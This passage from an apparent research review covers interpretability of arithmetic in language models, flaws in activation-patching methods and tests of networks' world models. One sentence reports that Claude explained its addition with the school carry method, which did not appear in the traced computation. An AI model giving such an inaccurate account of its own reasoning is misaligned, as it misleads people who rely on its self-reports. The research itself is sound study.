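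a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

The two coordinates on one circle and the position along the straight line trace out a helix as the number a increases. Four circles sharing that line give nine values in all. A number's position on the circle with period 10 gives its last digit, and its position on the circle with period 2 shows whether it is odd or even.

To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on the wrong first number and patched in an activation for the right one. They also patched in only the helix formula's prediction in place of the real activation. The table gives the largest increase in the logit of the correct sum at any layer of GPT-J.

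| What they patched in | Increase in logit |
|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The activation's leading principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 |

The helix does better than principal components, which is impressive because principal components are the directions in which activations vary most, chosen without regard to what they mean. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no causal effect, which shows that the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit any data.

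A helix for the sum a + b fitted GPT-J's activations well at the last position. Attention heads in layers 9 to 14 appear to bring the two numbers' helices to that position, where MLPs 14 to 18 appear to combine them into this helix and MLPs 19 to 27 turn the result into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this process as the clock algorithm from modular addition.

Kantamneni and Tegmark's identification of the clock algorithm goes beyond their evidence, because they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. The clock and pizza algorithms start and end with the same representations, so finding those representations does not show which algorithm the model uses. The researchers acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods working together. The helix also did worse than principal components on multiplication, integer division and a simple equation, so the models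 probably represent numbers in other ways.

### Tracing 36 + 59 through Claude

In 2025, Anthropic researchers examined a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the method from *Circuit Tracing*. This method trains a more interpretable component to imitate the model's MLPs, then traces how that component's features affect one another. The researchers found two main paths for computing 36 + 59.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path works out the last digit. A feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leads to one for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

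The last-digit feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table, but it is active in many contexts, including tables of astronomical measurements and academic citations. In a citation, the model can predict a volume's year of publication by adding its number to the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the feature for 9 and 9 in one citation, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Such interventions are important because the traced paths come from an imitation of the model's MLPs, which may not work exactly as the originals do.

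When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1, but that procedure did not appear in the trace.

### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears when one compares what the neurons do. Suppose a neuron's input is the wave

cos(2π(a + b − 4)/10)

This equals 1 when the sum ends in 4, 0.81 when it ends in 3 or 5, and less otherwise. If the neuron is active only when the value exceeds 0.9, Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a heuristic for results ending in 4. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as reading the circle with period 10. A slower wave, with period 100, would similarly produce a neuron that is active for a range of results.

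Both descriptions can therefore be true of the same neuron, but it is still unclear whether the waves describe all the important neurons or only some of them. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with sums of waves and straight lines in a, b and a + b. This gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs, so a short formula covers most of what these neurons do but leaves a substantial part unexplained. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such periodic features exist but regard them as one part of a more complex mechanism. They also studied subtraction, multiplication and division, and found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important only for that operation, which a helix for addition does not explain.

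Claude's two paths for addition can be described either as one general algorithm or as many local rules. The last-digit feature resembles an entry in a lookup table, but a complete set of such entries would compute the last digit of every sum exactly, just as the local checks in the binary circuit compute every carry.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest link between the accounts. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February, instead of moving around a circle of twelve months. When the researchers patched the relevant part of the activation from month questions into ordinary addition prompts, the model output the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large as matches.

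Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. The same neurons handle plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Zero ablation can itself damage the model, so the reverse test is more convincing. When they set every other neuron in that MLP to zero instead, accuracy was still 86%.

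The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the work from the interpretability company where some of the team are based, explains the division of labour with 6 + 8:

| Period | Remainder of 6 | Remainder of 8 | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

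The longer periods distinguish 14 from 4, 24 and other numbers with the same last digit.

Together, these neurons perform modular addition, although each one resembles a heuristic on its own. For example, one period-5 neuron responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five and the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. Each neuron's output is an arrow on the circle with period 5, and the arrows from the whole group add up to one that points to the correct remainder. A researcher who studied only single neurons would therefore find a collection of local rules and miss the modular addition.

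The design of Llama's MLPs also suggests how the model might do the multiplication that the clock algorithm requires. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other sum. In the calendar and clock questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons had one factor that responded to the starting month, day or hour and another that responded to the amount to add. In plain addition, however, both factors of every neuron responded to both numbers.

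Other parts of the account are incomplete. Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times their normal size to steer the answer by changing them, which suggests that later layers also use information from elsewhere. When only the 28 neurons were left in place, most of the errors came from sums of two large numbers, so the selection probably missed some neurons with long periods. They studied only one model in this detail and do not explain how it turns 14 into February.

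Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, studied three Llama models and found a small set of neurons that was important for arithmetic problems whether they were written in symbols, as word problems or as Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions.

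The result shows that the formats share neurons, but it is weaker evidence about how those neurons compute. Naganna and colleagues copied activations from layer 16 onwards at the last position, where a linear probe can already decode the answer. The copied activations may therefore have already contained the answer, in which case patching would work whether the neurons had computed it with heuristics or by adding angles. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also reviews the heuristic and the more structured accounts of arithmetic, and describes a unified explanation as an open problem.

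## Interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

In most of the causal evidence so far, researchers change an activation and the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. But the change can produce that output through a route the model never uses in ordinary runs. The experiment then succeeds, but the researchers draw the wrong conclusion about how the model works.

### A dormant pathway in a three-unit network

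*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda, illustrates the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. The input is a single number x, the hidden vector is h = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The network therefore returns its input, and the output comes entirely from h₃. Although h₁ also holds x, it has no effect on the output. Changing h₂ would strongly affect the output, but h₂ is zero for every input.

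Now suppose an experimenter patches this network along the single direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, using a source run on another number, x′:

v·h_source − v·h = (x′ − x)/√2

patched h = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

output = 2 × (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′

The output is exactly the same as if v held the network's copy of the input. The table compares this patch with simpler ones for x = 1 and x′ = 5.

| What the experimenter patches | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
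|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂, completely | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Patching along v works for every pair of inputs, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, the same as for patching h₃. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which searches for directions along which patching gives the predicted output, could return either one. Yet v involves only the first two units, and replacing the entire values of both has no effect.

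A patch can succeed for the wrong reason when it combines two directions. Activations along the *disconnected* direction differ between the two inputs but affect nothing later in the model. Activations along the *dormant* direction could change the output but are the same for both inputs. Patching along the sum of the two directions takes the difference between the inputs in the disconnected direction and adds half of it to the dormant one.

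MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In Othello-GPT, each MLP turns the outputs of 2,048 neurons into 512 numbers, so at least 1,536 independent directions of neuron activity have no effect on later layers. Dormant directions should be common too. If an early component passes a fact to a late one through the residual stream, every MLP in between receives that fact and could write to the direction the late component uses. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect most such MLPs to contain a direction that seems to carry the fact, whether or not the MLP uses it.

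In one example, from GPT-2 on the name-completion task, distributed alignment search (DAS) found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the two names. Earlier work, however, had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. A post on the DAS result, *An interpretability illusion for activation patching*, reports that patching the whole layer did not have the effect that patching this direction did.

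Dormant pathways may also explain why a small edit to one layer's weights can change a language model's answer to a factual question, even when that layer does not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a weight edit of this kind, so the edit may work by creating a new route to the answer.

"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" treats patches to the residual stream as less prone to this problem, and reports that DAS found a direction there that also passed the paper's other checks. This is reassuring for the main Othello edits, which acted on the residual stream. Those edits also used directions from probes trained to decode the board rather than to change the output, so nothing in the training rewarded finding a dormant pathway.

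### Whether the pathway is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They point out that the toy network can be seen as copying its input in more than one way. Its output can be rewritten as

2h₂ + h₃ = (h₁ + h₂) + (h₂ − h₁) + h₃ = x − x + x

On this description, h₁ + h₂ is a real copy of the input that h₂ − h₁ normally cancels. Patching along v changes the first copy but not the one that cancels it. Wu and colleagues see this as a fact about the network's causal structure that a good method should be able to discover. That view is reasonable if the question is which directions can control the output. It does not help someone who wants to know which copy determines the output in ordinary runs, because the first two always cancel.

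They also criticise the test that Makelov and colleagues used to identify illusory directions. The test removes the part of a direction that the output weights ignore and patches along the rest. If the effect shrinks greatly, the direction counts as illusory. For h₃, which everyone accepts as genuine, the remaining part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation for v, the misleading direction, gives 2.6, so h₃ does worse on the test.

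These figures depend on the length of the remaining vector. Wu and colleagues say that the original code rescaled it to length one, and that this would strengthen their objection. In the toy network, however, rescaling brings the output to 5 for both directions, so the test still fails to separate them.

Wu and colleagues also question how often this happens in real models. In the GPT-2 experiment, patching the suspect MLP directions produced the predicted name in only 0.0% to 4.2% of cases, while GPT-2 normally gets the task right 91.6% of the time. They regard this as a failure to find anything, and mention scores of around 85% in their own work on another language model. Makelov and colleagues had relied mainly on the difference between the two names' logits, which can shift a lot without changing the answer.

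The algebra proves that misleading directions can exist. The GPT-2 result is weak evidence that they produce high accuracy in practice. The dispute is also less of a clash between camps than the titles suggest, since Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the published version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

### Activations that ordinary runs never produce

The patched vector (3, 2, 1) is *off-distribution*, because no input to the toy network makes h₂ nonzero. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patching often produces off-distribution activations, even when both of the runs it combines are ordinary.

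Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. One run's activation lies at (r, 0), measured from the centre, and another's lies at (0, r). An experimenter who takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gets (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) = r√2

or about 1.41r, well outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that this problem is almost unavoidable. If the ordinary activations form a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes, mixing coordinates always stays inside only when the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In any other shape, the range of one coordinate depends on the value of another, so some mixtures fall outside.

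They then measured the effect in language models with seven or eight billion parameters. They tested adding the difference between two class averages, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping subspaces with a version of DAS. To compare clouds of activations, they used the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must move to match the other. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

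An off-distribution activation can be harmless. Suppose an intervention adds an unusual component d to a normal activation h, and the next layer multiplies the result by a matrix W. If Wd = 0, then W(h + d) = Wh and nothing later changes. An unusual value is also harmless if later layers use only its sign and the sign is normal. In work on Othello, researchers deliberately edited the network's representation of the board into unreachable positions to test whether it would still apply the rules.

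An unusual activation becomes a problem when it switches on something that is normally off. Grant and colleagues construct a small example in which three ReLU units classify an input as A if their outputs sum to more than zero and as B otherwise. Each class has two possible activations. The experimenter tries to turn B into A by adding the difference between the class averages, the method Karvonen used for the chess skill vector.

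| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit makes the network predict A in both B cases. In the first case, it works only through unit 3, which is never active on a real input of either class. In the second, it works through unit 1, which the network also uses for real A inputs. An experimenter who looked only at the predicted class would count both edits as equally successful.

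A side effect may also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a number supplied by the context to the example. After the edit to the first B case, the network answers C once that number exceeds 0.75, whereas for unedited inputs the number would have to exceed 1.25. Tests that only use contexts where the number is below 0.75 would not reveal the side effect.

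Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In the seven-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training with this penalty alone cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions it found worked better on classes outside the training set. But staying closer to natural activations does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive, and Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell harmful deviations from harmless ones.

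### Planting pathways in language models

A method for detecting false successes is hard to test, because nobody knows which successes in a real network are false. Liu and Chen got around this in September 2026 by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used two tasks, each with two possible answers. The model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is" in one task, and "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she" in the other.

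Each planted unit computes

ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly above the largest value of u·x on any test prompt. The unit's output is therefore zero on every prompt, and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention that pushes u·x above b switches the unit on. Liu and Chen can then switch the planted pathways off and repeat the intervention. If the predicted answer disappears, the intervention had succeeded for the wrong reason.

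They planted four kinds of pathway. One used new units that influence the answer directly. Another added a signal to a single existing neuron, and a third spread the signal over 64 neurons. The fourth spread it over 128 neurons but kept each neuron's value within its normal range, so only the combination of values was unusual. In total, they ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 set-ups.

On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen found that false successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, so a large distance from natural activations at the point of the intervention was not a useful warning sign. They measured how well the distance to the nearest natural activation separated the two groups, using the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 if every false success is farther away than every genuine one and 0.5 if distance is uninformative. The AUC was between 0.21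 and 0.46. They suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change to the activation change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

They had more success looking at what happens after the intervention. They first record the range of each later MLP neuron in ordinary runs that give the same answer. They then repeat the intervention with every neuron *clamped*, meaning forced to stay within its range, and measure how much of the answer's lead over the alternative disappears:

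hidden-pathway contribution = (lead without clamping − lead with clamping) / typical lead in ordinary runs

Negative values count as zero. A variant first moves the later activations towards those from the most similar ordinary runs, which should also correct unusual combinations. The table gives the range of scores across all models and both tasks.

| Measure | Some neurons leave their normal range | All neurons stay in their normal range |
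|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving towards similar runs, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores in the middle column follow partly from how a false success is defined. Clamping a planted unit that is always zero in ordinary runs switches it off, which is almost the same operation used in that definition. Liu and Chen treat these cases as a sanity check. The last column is the harder test, and no measure was reliable on it across all models and tasks.

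DAS often found the planted pathways when they were present during its training. With the three kinds of pathway that push neurons out of range, the planted pathway supplied more than half of the answer's lead in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task. On the agreement task, the share of such successes was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen attribute the low GPT-2 figure to the strong natural signal for singular and plural, which makes a shortcut less useful.

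Even a DAS direction fitted to the original model can mislead if the experimenter applies it too strongly. Liu and Chen trained other DAS directions before adding any pathways, then applied them at up to four times the normal strength. In the Pythia models, 39% to 63% of the resulting successes on the pronoun task came mainly through the pathways that push neurons out of range.

In GPT-2, training DAS with a penalty on unusual activity in later layers made it rely less on the same planted pathways in the pronoun task. The share of successes that depended mainly on those pathways fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty helped less when DAS was barred from the directions that carry most of the natural signal. It made DAS succeed less often, with the largest drop from 66% to 17%, but at least 92% of the remaining successes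 still depended mainly on the planted pathways.

### How many successes look suspect in ordinary models

Planted pathways show what can go wrong but not how often, so Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to unmodified models. They called a success suspect if clamping removed more than a typical lead. With standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes were suspect in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen2.5-7B.

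More suspect cases appeared when DAS was forced to search in unlikely places, barred from the direction it had found before and from the one or four directions along which activations vary most. On the agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes were then suspect (49 of 154 in one version and 47 of 155 in the other). All of them came from interventions at the last word of the prompt. The restricted search succeeded only 6% of the time. In Pythia-6.9B, it succeeded far more often when barred from one main direction, and none of its 2,232 successes were suspect.

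Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates because they cannot confirm how the unmodified model normally reaches its answer. Later layers may also react to the clamping itself, which would make an intervention seem more dependent on unusual activity than it is. The low figures for standard interventions, including the 0.8%, cover only the kind of false success that the test can detect. With the same threshold, the test caught 80% to 94% of false successes from pathways that push neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those from unusual combinations of normal values.

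These were all language tasks. When a task has only two answers, any pathway that pushes hard enough towards one of them will produce some successes. An Othello edit has to produce the whole set of legal moves on an altered board, which a stray pathway is much less likely to do by chance. But only running the test on Othello-GPT would show whether the 0.8% applies to it.

### Aligning any network with any algorithm

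Standard DAS may only rotate the activation space before it swaps coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers allow any invertible map φ. The experimenter applies φ to the activation, swaps some of the resulting numbers with those from another run, and applies φ⁻¹ to get back to an activation. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, there is always a map that makes every such swap produce the output that the algorithm predicts, whichever algorithm the researchers propose:

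- The possible inputs can be listed, as text strings can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest why such a map can exist. Because each activation comes from only one input, φ can compute the algorithm's values for that input and store them in separate coordinates. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can map the result to an activation that leads to the output the algorithm would give.

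In the earlier example of adding three numbers modulo 7, the proposed algorithm adds the first two numbers first. Suppose the network instead starts with the last two. The base input is (2, 3, 1) and the source is (4, 6, 5). An unrestricted map can identify both inputs, compute the sum of the first two numbers in each, and replace the base's 5 with the source's 3. It can then produce an activation that makes the network output 3 + 1 = 4. The swap succeeds even though the network never computed the sum of the first two numbers. A probe powerful enough to compute the fact it is supposed to decode has the same problem.

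Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as nonlinear maps, first on the task of judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. With linear maps, the proposed algorithm matched the early layers of a trained three-layer network much better than the last one. With a nonlinear map, it matched all the layers almost perfectly, so the variables no longer appeared to be located in particular layers. The most complex map also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random parameters.

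A further experiment tested Pythia models on name completion. The proposed algorithm checks whether the names appear in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to", then chooses the name that was not repeated. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size tested. The theorem does not cover these results, because it assumes that the network can do the task. In a 410-million-parameter model, a complex map was almost perfect at every stage of training, although the model only started to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Accuracy with a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

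The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples. One proposed algorithm for the pairs task stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map tested. The name-completion maps had low accuracy on names that had not appeared in training, apparently because they had learned to handle particular names instead of a general variable for the order of the names.

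### What linear maps rule out

Restricting the map to a rotation stops it from identifying each input and computing the algorithm itself. The results during Pythia's training suggest that a high score then depends much more on how the network has arranged its activations. The restriction is not a complete safeguard, because the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 is linear, and so were the DAS directions that picked out Liu and Chen's planted pathways. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task.

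A search limited to rotations can also miss real structure. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's magnitude, so the vectors for the same symbol at two positions lie along a single line. Because no linear subspace holds one position alone, the search would miss this arrangement.

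Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a milder conclusion. An unrestricted map still lets researchers control the network, because they can use it to find the activation that will produce each result, but it may lack explanatory value. They imagine a child who can say whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child is really comparing relations, the same ability should work for a pair of arrows. Similarly, an algorithm found inside a network should help predict what the network does on inputs that weren't used to find it, and a map that works only on familiar inputs doesn't help with that.

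If a rotation found on some inputs also works on new ones, researchers have little reason to try a more flexible map. If only a nonlinear map works, they need to show that it also works on new values and that the same kind of map fails on an untrained network.

### Controls for an intervention experiment

No single control catches every false success, because they have different causes.

| Control | What it can reveal | What can still pass |
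|---|---|---|
| Random edits of the same size | Almost any disturbance produces the effect | A fitted direction that uses a dormant pathway |
| Swaps with values left out of the search | The map has memorised particular cases | A dormant pathway that works for every value |
| The same search on an untrained network | The map can do the computation itself | A misleading direction that exists only after training |
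| A patch of the whole component | The rest of the component normally cancels the effect | A pathway that opens in a later component |
| Clamping of later neurons | The effect needs neurons outside their normal range | An unusual combination of normal values |

A strong edit can activate pathways that a weak one does not, so it helps to test the real edit at several strengths as well as compare it with random edits. If the edit works only when it is much larger than the difference between two natural activations, it may be acting through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

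Swaps held out for testing need to include new values, not just new pairs of familiar ones. Liu and Chen tested DAS on new pairs of prompts, and it still succeeded through the planted pathways. Sutter and colleagues exposed the weakness of their nonlinear maps only when they changed the names themselves. In modular addition, the equivalent test would fit the map on some intermediate sums and test it on the others.

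The comparison with an untrained network is fair only if both searches use the same kind of map, the same number of swapped coordinates and the same amount of training. Another useful control is to run the search on a trained network that cannot do the task, as Sutter and colleagues did with the smallest Pythia models. A high score there cannot come from an algorithm that the network uses to get the answer right.

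Clamping takes more care in a board game than in a task with two answers. Liu and Chen compare each intervention with ordinary runs that give the same answer, but an edited Othello board may have a set of legal moves that never occurs in the recorded games, especially if the board is unreachable. A researcher could instead test one move at a time. To check an edit that should make B7 legal, they could record each later neuron's range over ordinary positions where B7 is legal, clamp the neurons to those ranges, and see whether the edited network still predicts B7.

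## Checking internal evidence against behaviour on unusual inputs

An edit that passes all of these controls is evidence only about the inputs on which researchers tried it. A network may track the state in ordinary sequences but not in unusual ones. Testing it on unusual inputs is therefore an important check, but a wrong output is not enough to identify the cause. For example, the Manhattan taxi network produced impossible routes, and researchers took two years to work out why.

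### Why next-token accuracy can mislead

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified Connect Four to illustrate the problem. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and lining up four has no effect. A column is a legal move unless it is full, so the state is the number of discs in each column. A program that always gives every column a probability of one-seventh uses no information about the board. Yet if the board has 1,000 rows, the program predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

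Two states can also allow the same next moves and differ only much later. Suppose the board has six rows, and boards A and B differ only in their first two columns:

| Board | Discs in column 1 | Discs in column 2 | Playing column 1 three times | Playing column 1 four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | Legal | Legal |
| B | 3 | 2 | Legal | Illegal |

No sequence of up to three moves distinguishes A from B. Once states that never differ have been merged, the Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that every pair of remaining states has a continuation that distinguishes them, but that continuation may be long.

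Vafa and colleagues prove that a network must have recovered the whole system if it identifies exactly the legal next tokens after every possible history. A network that is right 99% of the time may not have recovered it, because the other 1% may contain every case in which the system's state matters.

### The compression and distinction tests

Vafa and colleagues therefore test whole continuations. The *compression* test takes two histories that reach the same state, such as the Othello games C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5, so the same continuations are possible after both. The experimenter samples 30 continuations from the network after one history and checks whether the network also accepts them after the other, meaning that it gives every token a probability above 1%. The pair fails if the network rejects even one token in any of the continuations.

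The *distinction* test takes two histories that reach different states. It looks at the shortest continuations that are legal after one history but not the other, such as playing column 1 four times in the example. Two scores compare these with the continuations that the network accepts after only one of the histories:

precision = share of the network's distinguishing continuations that are correct

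recall = share of the true distinguishing continuations that the network finds

Both tests are necessary. The program that always outputs one-seventh passes every compression test because it accepts every continuation of every history, but its recall is zero.

The compression test is also very strict. If a network had an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each of a pair's 30 continuations, it would pass only 55% of pairs (0.98³⁰). A middling score can therefore come from rare errors.

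### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi rides. Each ride is written as an origin and a destination, then compass directions such as N or SW, then a token that ends the ride. The state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, another on shortest routes after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

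| Training rides | Top prediction legal | Position decoded by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The legality figures are rounded, and no network was perfect. The random-walk network distinguished different states almost perfectly but failed the compression test about half the time. It would have scored 100% if the continuations had been only one turn long.

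The low recall of the other two networks is harder to interpret. A network with a perfect map could still give a probability below 1% to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, because it rarely saw such turns in training. The test would count that street as missing from the network's map. This can't explain low compression scores, because the compression test only requires the network to make the same predictions after both histories.

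To see what the errors looked like, Vafa and colleagues had each network generate 6,400 rides and fitted a street map to them. Their procedure uses real streets wherever it can and adds a street only when a ride takes an impossible turn. It chooses the street that lets it follow the rest of the ride for longest. Even for the random-walk network, the resulting map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. As a control, they fitted a map to correct rides in which they had changed turns at random, matching the network's error rate. This map was much closer to the real one.

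The control rules out random slips as the explanation, but the network could still have the right map and track the taxi's position incorrectly. It could then produce several turns in a row that fit another part of the city, and the procedure would have to add streets that don't exist to account for them.

The networks also differed in how well they handled detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of each network's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid rides fell from 99% to 8% for the network trained on shortest routes and from 96% to 3% for the one trained with traffic. For the random-walk network, the share stayed near 100%, but it fell to 74% when they replaced 75% of the turns.

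Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two Othello networks from 2022. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for recall, which agrees with the successful edits to its internal board. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures. Part of its compression failure may be reasonable, because the order of moves can reveal something about the players and therefore about their next moves. But when 10% of its moves were replaced with random legal ones, only 5% of its games remained legal, so it did handle unusual positions badly.

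Improving one score can lower another. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a network to predict several tokens ahead improved its compression score on taxi rides but slightly lowered its distinction precision. The network's representations of histories with similar futures had become more alike, including some that should have stayed distinct. The paper's second method, latent semantic enhancement, improved compression further without this loss of precision.

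### Moving the taxi inside the network

In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues examined the internals of the random-walk network. They could decode almost every intersection, so they tested whether the network uses this encoded position to choose its turns.

Suppose intersections X and T are each one turn away from the same destination, but the taxi has to go west from X and north from T. When the taxi arrives at X, the experimenter subtracts the direction for X from the activation at layer 11 and adds the direction for T. If the network relies on its encoded position, it should now output north.

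| Edit | Turns that suit the new position |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Directions for random intersections | 8% |
| Probe directions, at the best layer | 59% |
| Directions from average activations | 93% |

The most successful directions came from taking the average activation at one intersection and subtracting the average over all intersections. A linear probe decoded the position almost as accurately as these averages, at 98.1% compared with 99.7%. But researchers who edited only with the probe's weights would have greatly underestimated how much the network uses its position.

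### How overlapping directions cause illegal turns

The network has 4,516 intersection directions, but 90% of their variance lies in only 244 dimensions, so many of them overlap. Researchers call this arrangement *superposition*. A signal for one intersection also raises the scores of others with similar directions. If the signal has strength w and the cosine similarity between the true direction and a wrong one is c, the true intersection leads by

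lead = w − cw = w(1 − c)

With c = 0.65, the lead is 175 at a signal strength of 500, but only 70 at a strength of 200. Other activity in the same dimensions acts as noise and can overturn a small lead.

Most of these mix-ups are harmless. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to be encoded in similar directions, so the intersection that the network mistakes for the true one usually allows the turn it makes. The network also uses the positions it encoded earlier in the ride, which helps it recover. If the signal weakens further, however, the network can mistake the true intersection for a less similar one. It may then choose a turn that is legal there but impossible where the taxi actually is.

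The signal was weakest when the taxi had already made many turns and was still far from its destination, a situation that training almost never included. Training rides typically started nine turns from the destination, while the pairs used for the reconstructed maps were typically 32 turns apart. States at least 60 turns into a ride and 20 from the destination made up 0.1% of ordinary states but 5.4% of those in the test. They accounted for 57% of the rides that ended in an illegal turn.

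Beckmann and colleagues also caused such errors deliberately. They took 400 states in which the network had the right position and pushed the activation towards a wrong intersection. At the strongest setting, the network's top choice became illegal in 48% of cases, and all of those turns were legal at the wrong intersection. Random pushes of the same size produced illegal turns in 12% of cases. The network was therefore making the errors we would expect from a mistaken position.

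As a further test, they added the direction for the taxi's true intersection after every turn.

| Test | Normal run | True position strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Successful rides with detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

These figures show that the network's later layers can make better use of a clear position signal than of the one the network normally computes. They do not measure what the network can do by itself, because the experimenters supplied the correct position. Some failures remain, so either the weak position signal is not the only cause or strengthening it at one layer is not enough to fix it.

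### What the compression test was measuring

A network can fail a compression test even when it represents two histories as reaching the same state. Beckmann and colleagues decoded the position at the end of both histories in 146 pairs and found the correct, shared intersection every time, including in all 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures arose later, during the continuations.

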